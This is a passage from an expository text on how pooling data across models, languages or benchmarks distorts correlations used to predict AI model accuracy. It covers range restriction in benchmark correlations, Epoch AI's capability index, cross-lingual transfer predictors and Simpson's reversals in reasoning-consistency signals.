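Salaudeen and colleagues say this result isn't evidence that vision-language models resist spurious correlations. Nobody trained these models specifically on the familiar data, so both sets may be new to them. Or both may have been in the training data, since many of the datasets are public. Either way, the comparison is no longer between familiar and new data. Their argument seems right, but the experiment also limits the original finding. The inverse relation holds for models that learned the task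 from a particular set of familiar data, and isn't a fixed property of the pictures. A hospital choosing between general-purpose models therefore can't assume that the better ones will fail on these subsets.

In an earlier version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of example. In the conference proceedings, they changed this to the more careful "can be an artifact". Even "artifact" is a little strong, because the pooled line correctly describes average accuracy on the new data and is misleading only when treated as a description of every part.

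### Slices chosen in advance

A hospital usually starts with a subset it can name, such as children or images from one scanner. OODSelect shows that a line with a correlation of 0.86 isn't guaranteed to hold for such a subset, but it doesn't estimate how likely the line is to fail there.

Accuracy on ordinary subsets of the test images often follows the line. Kaplun and colleagues found that accuracy on the dogs in the second ImageNet test rose closely with overall accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. The methods fail when a strong spurious correlation defines the groups. But when the researchers applied five of them to each of the seven PACS categories, the average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. These correlations are indirect evidence, because the methods don't simply use accuracy on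 familiar data.

The most worrying slices of data are those where a shortcut from the training data stops working. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, defined such slices before training any models. In one dataset, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so the minority slice was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. They trained 500 models on each dataset and plotted accuracy on the minority against accuracy on the majority. The points formed a curve, and in some stretches, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. The curve was much closer to a straight line in datasets where the minority was rare but no shortcut was involved.

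In the main experiments, the familiar data were 90% majority and 10% minority, and the new data were half and half. Suppose a new model gains 4 points on the majority and loses 3 on the minority. Its accuracy rises by 3.3 points on familiar data and by 0.5 points on new data, so it moves up on both axes of Miller's plot while getting worse at recognising outdoor cats. Only a separate score for the minority would reveal that loss. If the model loses 5 points on the minority instead, its accuracy still rises by 3.1 points on familiar data but falls by 0.5 points on new data.

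## Predicting one language-model benchmark from others

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be answering graduate-level science questions or fixing bugs in real software. Nobody can write a benchmark for every use, so people usually judge how a model will do on an untested task by its scores on tested ones. This works only if models that do well on one kind of task also do well on others.

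Language models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Bigger networks, more training data and better training methods raise scores on many tasks at once. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds two less flattering reasons: developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and they work to raise their scores on benchmarks they already know.

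### Epoch AI's correlations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. Benchmarks on different subjects correlated almost as strongly (median 0.68) as benchmarks on the same subject (median 0.79).

Epoch's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and a later passage swaps the 0.68 and 0.79 figures. Presumably 0.79 is the figure for benchmarks on the same subject, since Epoch also writes that correlations across subjects are "nearly as high" as those within them.

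Some of the correlations are also very uncertain, because a pair of benchmarks could share as few as five models. With five models, the rank correlation between two unrelated benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.5. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agree only weakly, according to work summarised in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), so the pattern doesn't extend to every kind of test.

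A more important limitation, Epoch points out, is that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates tend to correlate more highly with each other, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

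Release date therefore has the same effect here as career age had for scientists. A benchmark can look like a good predictor because it separates the models of 2021 from those of 2025, which their release dates already do. But a model starts each benchmark from zero, so accumulation can't inflate these correlations as it did with the h-index.

### A model with one general ability

The simplest account of the correlations is a one-factor model. Each language model $m$ has a single general ability $\theta_m$, and its score on benchmark or slice $k$ is

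$$y_{mk} = a_k + \lambda_k\,\theta_m + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

The intercept $a_k$ reflects how easy the slice is. The loading $\lambda_k$ is how many points the score rises for each extra point of ability. The residual $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that slice. If ability has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the residual has standard deviation $s$, the correlation between ability and the score is

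$$r = \frac{\lambda\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda^2\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

Suppose the loading is 1 and the residual standard deviation is 3 points. Across all models from the past several years, ability might have a standard deviation of 10, which gives a correlation of 10/√109, or about 0.96. Among current rivals, ability might have a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. If ability and the residuals are normally distributed, the more able of two models gets the higher score in 91% of random pairs from the whole population, but in only 60% of pairs of current rivals.

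This is due only to range restriction. The typical error is 3 points in both cases, and a buyer who picks the more capable of the competing models is still more likely to get the better performer.

However, nobody can observe a model's ability, so people have to predict from scores on other benchmarks, which contain residuals of their own. If the other benchmark has the same loading and residual spread, a 20-point lead of a new model over an old one mostly carries over, because it is nearly all ability. Little of a 5-point lead between two rivals carries over, because it is mostly residual. The slope of one score on the other is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + s^2)$, which is 100/109 across all models and 1/10 among rivals.

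The table compares three predictors, assuming that each cohort of models is as closely bunched as the current rivals. For comparison, guessing the cohort's average score for every rival has a typical error of 3.2 points.

| Predictor of the slice | Correlation, all models | Correlation, rivals | Slope, all models | Slope, rivals | Typical error of the pooled line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
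| Average of 14 other benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| One other benchmark | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 4.2 |

When a forecast uses a single benchmark, the slope among rival models differs from the pooled slope, even if one general ability explains all the correlation between benchmarks and every loading is the same. The problem is therefore not just range restriction. A buyer who uses the pooled line would expect nine tenths of a rival's lead to reappear on the new slice, but only one tenth will. The buyer would do better to ignore the benchmark and assume that the rivals will tie. Averaging many benchmarks mostly fixes this because the residuals cancel out.

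### Epoch's index and its own components

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more careful version of such an average. Epoch assumes that each model has one capability number and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Leaving aside points won by guessing, the expected score is an S-curve:

$$\text{score}_{mk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{slope}_k\,(\text{capability}_m - \text{difficulty}_k)}}$$

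A statistical program then fits the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An early version combined scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

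The S-curve matters for comparisons between rival models. An extra point of capability raises a model's score about a fifth as much at 95% as it does at 50%. A straight line fitted to models of all ages would therefore be much too steep for the newest ones on a benchmark where they score close to the maximum. The index allows for this, but it can't recover differences that the ceiling has already removed from the scores.

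Epoch reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. It adds that high values are expected, since each benchmark is also an input to the index. To see how much this matters, take a plain average of $k$ benchmarks that all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. The correlation between the average and any one of its components is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

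If 15 benchmarks were completely unrelated, each would still have a correlation of 0.26 with their average, because it is part of that average. With a pairwise correlation $\rho$ of 0.73, the figure is 0.86. It is still 0.84 if the benchmark is left out of the average, so the overlap adds very little among models of all ages. Most of the 0.90 probably comes from whatever raises all the scores together, including the passage of time.

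Among close rivals, the overlap matters much more. In the one-factor example, two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.10 among rivals. The average of 15 benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.40 with each of its components, but only 0.25 with a benchmark outside it. Checking an index against its own components would therefore considerably overstate how well it ranks current models on a new task.

### Developers who build for different things

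In the one-factor model, the residuals have no pattern. But developers have different priorities, which can lead to different loadings. Suppose that for each point of general ability, developer A's models gain 1 point on some slice and developer B's gain half a point, and that both developers' models would score the same at an ability of 0. If both have released models with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 20, the pooled slope is 0.75. At an ability of 20, the pooled line is 5 points too low for A and 5 points too high for B.

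The slope is different within each developer, and comparing rivals by ability can be even more misleading. If B's latest model has an ability of 20 and A's has 19, a buyer who goes by general ability will choose B, even though A's model scores 9 points higher on this slice. Higher ability goes with a higher score within each developer's range, but not between these two models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a pattern of this kind in real scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its largest weights were positive. This component is the general capability that the index tries to measure.

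The second component had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model operates software or does office work over many steps, and negative weights on video and image understanding and very hard mathematics. It got its name because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The author thought the component matched Anthropic's known priorities.

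The second component was only borderline significant by the usual check, which compares each component with those found in random data of the same shape. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which could have strengthened or blurred such a pattern. Claudiness is therefore a plausible but poorly measured sign of specialisation. It looks more like a different intercept than a different slope. If Claude's loadings were the cause, the gap should have grown with general ability, but the two highest Claudiness scores belonged to versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, not to the more capable Claude models that followed.

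Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built such differences into their forecasts. A scaling law predicts performance from a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. They found a single law for all models inadequate, and gave each family of models (Llama 3, for example) its own starting level on several abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions:

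$$\theta_{\text{model}} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \beta^{\top} x_{\text{model}}$$

Here $x$ represents the model's size and training data, and $\beta$ converts them into abilities. Each benchmark score depends on these abilities in different proportions. From the scores of hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks, the team concluded that patterns specific to skills and model families described the scores better than one overall law.

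Families can differ in their intercept $\alpha$ but share the same $\beta$, so the framework assumes that extra size and data add the same amount to every family's abilities. Sharing $\beta$ keeps the number of quantities to estimate manageable, which matters when a family has only a handful of models. But the framework can't detect a family whose models gain less on some skill as they grow, which is the case where A and B above would mislead a buyer.

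### How much survives among models of the same date

Removing the effect of release date directly tests the parallel with career age. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this with a 6 July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot included 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that use software tools.

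In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted from each score the value predicted from release date alone and repeated the analysis, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%.

That drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one row for each of the 89 distinct models, the drop was 24 points. Even so, a large general factor remained among models after adjustment for date, which is a better result for benchmarks than the example with 0.96 and 0.32 might suggest.

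Zhu found similar evidence in a second test, which hid one of the four professional benchmarks at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. The average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden one, while release date and size alone accounted for 46%. If adding date and size to the average would not make its predictions worse, benchmark scores must explain at least 58% of the variation that date and size leave unexplained. Three factors did slightly better than the plain average, at 81%, but did worse than it with some of the prediction methods that fitted less well.

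Models released in the same month can still differ enormously in ability, because they include small, cheap models and the same model at different effort settings. A buyer choosing between three leading models faces a much narrower range of ability than Zhu's adjusted data contain. Zhu advises such a buyer to look at comparisons within one release window, because a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects their release dates.

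Krakauer used 39 major models from 2019 to 2025 and calculated correlations within four periods. On four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.72 in the earliest period, then 0.90, 0.73 and finally 0.43 for models released from September 2024. The four periods contain three, eight, seven and four models. A correlation among four models can take almost any value by chance, so the last figure is weak evidence for Krakauer's suggestion that developers have begun to specialise.

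Krakauer also subtracted a straight-line time trend, which explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each of five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but the 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks, so the comparison understates the fall. If five benchmarks are about equally correlated, with average correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is about $(1 + 4r)/5$. For the same 19 models, that share was 90% before the trend was subtracted and 77% after, which implies that the average correlation fell from about 0.88 to 0.71. This is a moderate loss. It might be larger with a better trend, because scores follow S-curves and subtracting a straight line leaves bends that the benchmarks partly share.

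Language models' capability clearly rises with release date. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the rank correlation between the two is 0.88 across 757 models. The paper's capability measure also has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models, but this is not strong confirmation that both are right, because "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks," as the paper notes.

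### Model size as a cause

Models also differ in size, and greater size raises ability and therefore scores on many tasks at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. If scores on a mathematics test correlate as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with scores on another mathematics test, there is little reason to think models have a separate mathematical ability.

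The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted an S-curve predicting each task's score from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and correlated the parts of the scores that the curve didn't explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Model size predicted some scores far better than others, explaining only 12% of the variation on a logic puzzle about who is lying but 52% on a task about humorous misspellings.

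In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns argued that this factor was mostly a proxy for model size, and proposed a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. The two largest factors in that model had similar shares, 41% and 36%.

Two results weaken the argument. First, a version with the same S-curve but without model size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The change from straight lines to S-curves therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size had little effect. Second, size explained only about 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor, so more than half must come from something else, such as better data or training.

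The thesis also tests forecasting. Kearns hid one task at a time, fitted a line to the 80% of models that scored lowest on that task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

Results for single tasks varied much more than these averages suggest. On the puzzle about lying, the structured model's squared error was 0.48 for the weaker models and 4.84 for the strongest, so the pattern among weak models predicted the strong models' scores poorly. This was a harsh test because the strongest models were the top fifth by score on the hidden task, which guarantees that many of them did better than expected. But anyone forecasting next year's models also has to predict scores beyond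 the range used to fit the line.

Controlling for size removes a real difference between models, whereas separating careers by age partly removed an illusion. Larger models are better at many tasks, so a buyer who can afford any size should want the forecast to include that difference. A buyer who needs a model that runs on a laptop will compare only small ones, so 0.48 is the more relevant figure for that decision.

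### Which models to compare

When researchers publish a new benchmark, they often show that it ranks models similarly to established benchmarks. This is called benchmark agreement testing. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models to examine how the choice of models affects the measured agreement. They mostly used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

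For each pair of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues drew some sets of models at random from the whole list and others as runs of neighbours in the ranking, such as third to seventh. Agreement between the benchmarks was lower for neighbours, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the small differences between neighbours, which make their order unstable. This is range restriction. Their results don't show whether slopes differ as well.

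Their advice includes using at least ten models, choosing them at random from the full range, and reporting agreement separately for runs of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. The separate reports matter most to a buyer, because random choice from the full range makes the result more stable but also produces high agreement that disappears among the models a buyer is likely to consider.

Some later work still relies on a wide range of model sizes. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) rate benchmarks partly by their agreement with others in the same field, and count an average tau above 0.7 as high. Their 11 models range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so a benchmark could earn a good rating mainly by distinguishing very small models from large ones.

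An older experiment tested agreement for narrower topics. In *ONEBench to Test Them All*, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from several collections, let users search the pool for a concept such as neuroscience, and ranked models on the questions the search returned. To allow for the noise in any small test, they compared these rankings with rankings from the same number of random questions.

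| Questions used | Agreement of random questions with the overall ranking (tau) | Agreement of questions on one concept (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The gap is small, but it persists when there are enough questions to make noise negligible, so the models did differ in their strengths. With 10,000 questions, a tau of 0.91 means that the ranking for a concept reversed 4% to 5% of model pairs, compared with 1% for random questions. But the models differed so much in quality that most pairs would have been easy to order on any topic. Ghosh and colleagues saw much more variation in which models came top, which is expected if modest differences between topics matter only when models are nearly equal in general ability.

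### One deep ability or many bought together

A dominant common factor in benchmark scores could have different causes. Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers fund work on all of these abilities.

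The correlations that remain after adjusting for release date are compatible with both the deep world and the contingent world. If separate abilities had merely improved in the same years, their correlation should vanish among models of the same date. But a developer with more money can buy more of every ability than a poorer one can in the same month, so the contingent world also predicts a common factor among contemporaries. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic tasks apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this weak evidence, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is a stronger sign.

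*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* gives another reason not to infer a single ability from scores alone. Across 32 models and 89 benchmarks, correlations between benchmark scores were uniformly high. The paper also describes each benchmark by the kinds of ordinary text that models had to predict well to score well on it, and these descriptions differed more between benchmarks. Benchmarks that draw on different training material can evidently still rank models in much the same way.

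The two worlds differ most for a slice that no benchmark covers, such as questions about the tax law of a small country. If general ability rises by 10 points over the next year, the slice should also improve by about 10 points in the deep world, where its loading is 1. In the contingent world, it improves only if somebody works on it or on something close to it, so the gain could be zero. We can't tell from the correlation of 0.73 which will happen, because it comes only from tasks that somebody cared about enough to measure, and developers tend to work on what people measure.

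Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Tests on which leading models score poorly also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalise seem more common than they are.

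The disagreement matters less for choosing between current rival models. Even in the deep world, the more capable of two rivals in the one-factor example does better on the slice only 60% of the time. In the contingent world, that figure could be close to 50%, or below it if the more capable model's developer had neglected the slice.

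## Predictors of language-model accuracy, pooled and split by group

Researchers can forecast where a language model will do well from benchmark scores, measurements taken inside the model, or whether it gives the same answer twice. In three studies from 2026, researchers calculated the relation between such predictors and accuracy both on pooled data and within each model, language or benchmark, so their results directly show the effect of pooling.

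### Choosing a language to learn from

In named-entity recognition, a program finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, organisation, place or date. In "African Union in Addis Ababa in January 2017", it should label "African Union" as an organisation and "Addis Ababa" as a place. Programs learn this from hand-labelled text, which is scarce in many African languages. Developers therefore often use cross-lingual transfer, in which they train a model on labelled text in one language (the source) and use it on another (the target).

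Accuracy depends heavily on the source language. *RunyaNER* (Asiimwe, Meyer and Buys, 2026) tested 20 source languages for Runyankore, a language spoken in Uganda. The average F1 score ranged from 0.06 with Ghomálá' to 0.58 with Kinyarwanda. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of the real names that it finds.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested whether developers can pick a good source without training on every candidate. A language model represents each sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let $s_i$ be the vector of sentence $i$ in the source language and $t_i$ the vector of its translation, both scaled to length 1. The *cosine gap* is

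$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i \cdot t_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_i \cdot t_j$$

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average over all pairs of sentences. A large gap means that a sentence is typically much closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences.

The team calculated the gap from 1,012 translated sentences for 12 African languages, which make 132 ordered pairs of source and target. With three models, there were 396 combinations of model and language pair. The rank correlation between the gap and F1 was −0.18 across all combinations, but positive within every model.

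| Model | Average cosine gap | Average F1 | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 | +0.37 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 | +0.51 |

AfriBERTa has by far the largest gaps and the lowest F1, so on a plot of all 396 points, its points lie below and to the right of the others. About two thirds of all pairs of points come from different models, and most of those pairs include AfriBERTa. These pairs suggest that a larger gap goes with worse transfer, and they outweigh the pairs within models. A developer who trusted the pooled figure would choose the source language with the smallest gap, which is usually a bad choice whichever model they use.

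The reversal depends on AfriBERTa alone. Of the other two models, the one with the larger average gap also has the higher average F1, so pooling only those two would probably give a positive correlation.

The gap probably isn't on the same scale in different models. Some models place all their sentence vectors in a narrow cone, so every cosine is high and every gap is small, however well the languages align. Other likely causes of AfriBERTa's low F1 are its size, the smallest of the three models, and its training data, which included only 6 of the 12 languages. Coverage isn't the whole explanation, though, because AfriBERTa averaged only 0.40 F1 even on target languages it had seen, while AfroXLM-R averaged 0.47 on languages it hadn't seen.

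Idris and colleagues also tested the distance between two languages in the family tree as a predictor. This distance is the same for every model, so pooling the models doesn't change its slope. For named entities, its correlations with F1 in the three models had absolute values of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.40. The cosine gap had a stronger correlation in two of the three.

Splitting the results by model still pools the 12 target languages, while a developer usually has one target in mind. Some targets are easier than others for every source, which could inflate the correlation within a model. For AfroXLM-R, the correlation was 0.44 among targets in the training data and 0.09 among the rest.

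A more direct test ranks the 11 possible sources for each target. The source with the largest gap was the best one for 6 of the 12 targets with AfriBERTa, 3 with AfroXLM-R and 4 with Serengeti, compared with about 1 expected by chance. The gap therefore helps in choosing a source, but the source with the largest gap is often not the best. The team trained each model only once on each source, so chance may have determined which source came first when scores were close.

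Asiimwe and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the target fixed and analysing each model separately. For one model, a similar cosine measure had a correlation of 0.60 with F1 across the 20 sources. This figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the model layer with the strongest correlation. Their measure also needs labelled text in the target language, which developers using transfer often don't have.

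### Deciding which examples need a stronger model

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, studied the decision of which questions to pass from a cheap model to an expensive one. A company can save money by using the cheap model for most questions and the expensive one only where it would help. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The data covered 15 African languages, with 600 test examples in each.

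The outcome was how much more probability the expensive model gave to the correct answer than the cheap one did. The possible predictors were 27 statistics of the vectors that language models produce for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each example. Three of them illustrate the effect of pooling:

- *Angular dispersion* is 1 minus the length of the average token vector, after scaling each vector to length 1. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 if they point in all directions.
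- *Effective rank* is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary. If a share $p_i$ of their variation lies along direction $i$, it equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, so variation spread evenly over ten directions gives 10.
- *Spectral concentration* is the share of the variation that lies along the largest direction.

The table shows rank correlations, adjusted for the cheap model's confidence, the number of tokens and how finely the tokenizer split the words.

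| Statistic | Variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion (layer 8) | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Spectral concentration (layer 12) | 3% | +0.044 | +0.099 |
| Effective rank (layer 12) | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Someone who chose a predictor by the size of its pooled correlation would pick angular dispersion and discard effective rank, but within languages the order of all three predictors is reversed. Angular dispersion has the largest pooled correlation mainly because it is higher in languages where the expensive model helps more. That difference is real, but a company can get the same information more easily by checking the question's language.

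The change for effective rank is harder to explain. Differences between languages account for only 4% of its variance and 13% of the variance in the outcome. By the usual rule for combining correlations, even a perfect positive correlation between the language averages would move the pooled figure only from −0.127 to about −0.05. The rest of the change may come from the adjustments for confidence and length, which can have different effects in pooled data and within each language. A small share of variance between groups therefore does not make an adjusted correlation safe to pool.

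Ogunade tested whether that share predicts how much pooling inflates a correlation. The two were closely related among the nine statistics from one model (0.92), but the figure was only 0.13 for each of the other two models, and Ogunade dropped the claim.

The effects that remain within languages are small. Effective rank accounts for about 1.6% of the variation in the ranks of the outcome within a language, and angular dispersion for about 0.4%. The correlation for effective rank is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.147 to −0.106 and it has the same sign in 12 of the 15 languages. But if the scores were normally distributed, someone using effective rank to guess which of two examples in the same language would gain more from the expensive model would be right only about 54% of the time.

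For a company, it matters more whether the expensive model turns a wrong answer into a right one. Effective rank's correlation with that outcome was +0.050 when languages were pooled and −0.027 within languages. The within-language correlation isn't statistically distinguishable from zero after correction for the number of statistics tested, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

Ogunade also tried automatically choosing which examples to run on the high-compute model, in the 11 languages where the low-compute model beat guessing. The low-compute model was right 42.6% of the time and the high-compute model 57.7%. With 60% of the full compute, choosing examples at random gave 51.9% accuracy, and a predictor trained on the internal statistics to forecast the gain in probability gave 52.4%. Training the predictor on changes in correctness instead raised this to 53.5%, while perfect choices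 would have given 68.8%. Ogunade concluded that none of the signals made selective use preferable to always running the high-compute model. That is true for accuracy, but a company short of computing power might still accept lower accuracy to reduce its bill.

### Answers that survive a second attempt

Pooling did little harm in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The team cut off each piece of reasoning after three quarters of its length, had the model finish it again and checked whether it reached the same answer. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 95.5% of its correct answers and 61.7% of its wrong ones. A system that answers a problem many times and takes a vote can therefore give more weight to answers that reappear.

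From the start, the team measured how well the signal separated right from wrong answers within each problem, then averaged over problems, because a vote compares answers to the same problem. This avoided one pooling error, which *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates with a score that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. If those are also the shares of correct answers, and there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the score has a pooled AUC of 0.95. But it is useless for voting because it gives every answer to the same question the same value.

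Iwase and colleagues also asked how reproduction depends on difficulty, measuring how easy a problem was for a model by the share of its attempts that were correct. In their main analysis, they pooled three mathematics contests (AIME, HMMT and Brumo) and found that models reproduced correct answers more often on easier problems. They worried that this might only reflect differences between the contests, which vary in difficulty, so they fitted a separate logistic regression for each of the five models on each benchmark.

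The slope for correct answers was positive and statistically significant in all 20 combinations, ranging from 2.7 to 6.6. For GPT-OSS-120B, the pooled slope was 5.1, and the slopes for the separate groups were 3.5, 5.0 and 6.2. A slope of 5.1 means that if the model reproduces half of its correct answers on problems it solves 25% of the time, it should reproduce about 93% on problems it solves 75% of the time.

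The result of 20 out of 20 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the combinations involve the only science benchmark, which the team had never pooled with another, so only 15 test the effect of pooling. The method also partly produces a positive slope on every benchmark, which helps explain why the slopes agree. Easiness is measured by how often a model normally solves a problem, and a model that ignored its earlier reasoning and started afresh would reproduce a correct answer exactly that often.

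Results were less consistent for wrong answers. The table shows how their reproduction changes as problems get easier; † marks slopes that differ significantly from zero.

| Model | Pooled | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.14 † | −0.14 | +1.92 † | +3.46 † |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.37 | −0.66 | +1.55 † | +0.81 |
| Nemotron3-30B | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.16 | +2.14 † |
| Nemotron2-9B | +0.07 | +0.51 | +0.37 | −0.07 |
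| Ministral3-14B | −0.75 † | −0.68 | −0.85 | −0.65 |

Two of the pooled slopes are significant. For GPT-OSS-120B, the slope comes from AIME and Brumo and doesn't hold on HMMT. For Ministral3-14B, the slopes are similar on all three contests, but none is significant alone because each contest has few problems. Pooling helped with Ministral3-14B by combining three weak signs of the same relation.

Pooled slopes near zero can also hide relationships within individual contests. GPT-OSS-20B has a clear positive slope on AIME. For Nemotron3-30B, the pooled slope is negative although all three separate slopes are positive, which is formally a Simpson's reversal. Brumo was easier for this model than HMMT (82% of attempts correct, against 71%), but the model reproduced only 15% of its wrong answers on Brumo, compared with 40% on HMMT. This difference between contests pulls the pooled slope down. The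 pooled slope is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so its sign is weak evidence, but it does not show that difficulty makes no difference on Brumo.

### Why pooling reversed one relation and spared another

The cosine gap met both conditions for severe distortion. Its average varied a lot between models (it was nearly nine times as large in AfriBERTa as in Serengeti), and its correlation with accuracy had opposite signs between models and within them. Angular dispersion also varied mostly between groups, in this case languages, but its correlation with accuracy had the same sign between languages and within them, so pooling exaggerated the correlation without reversing it.

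For reproduced correct answers, neither condition was strong. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 59% to 79% of its attempts across the three contests, a narrow spread given that its success rate on a single problem can range from 0% to 100%. The slopes within the contests were also similar. Pooling the same contests did distort the slope for Nemotron3-30B's wrong answers, so pooling can be harmless for one relation and misleading for another.

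In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted when a language model would fail to combine two facts that it knew, using a score for how much its internal representations of the facts overlap. More overlap should mean more errors, but in pooled data the score correlated at +0.18 with correct answers. The representations clustered by topic and question type, and the clusters differed in both overlap and accuracy. When the team subtracted each cluster's average from the representations before calculating the score, the correlation reversed to −0.21. Without that step, the score was no better than chance at finding failures.

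In all four studies, the groups came from the models, languages, benchmarks or representations, whereas the image researchers had searched for subsets on which a relation reversed. This makes the reversals in the four studies more convincing. *A Unified Theory of Scale* proves that someone who chooses three or more groups after seeing continuous data can give the group averages any correlation, unless the two variables are exactly linearly related.

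The range of models is narrow, however. Idris and Ogunade used models with at most about 560 million parameters that label text rather than generate it. Iwase's five models generate text, but all are open models, and the method needs access to the full reasoning, which many commercial systems hide. The pooled correlation of −0.18 comes from 396 combinations but only three models, so the relation between groups is much less certain than the number of combinations suggests. A fourth model with large gaps and good transfer could have made the correlation positive.

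## Upgrading from one model version to the next

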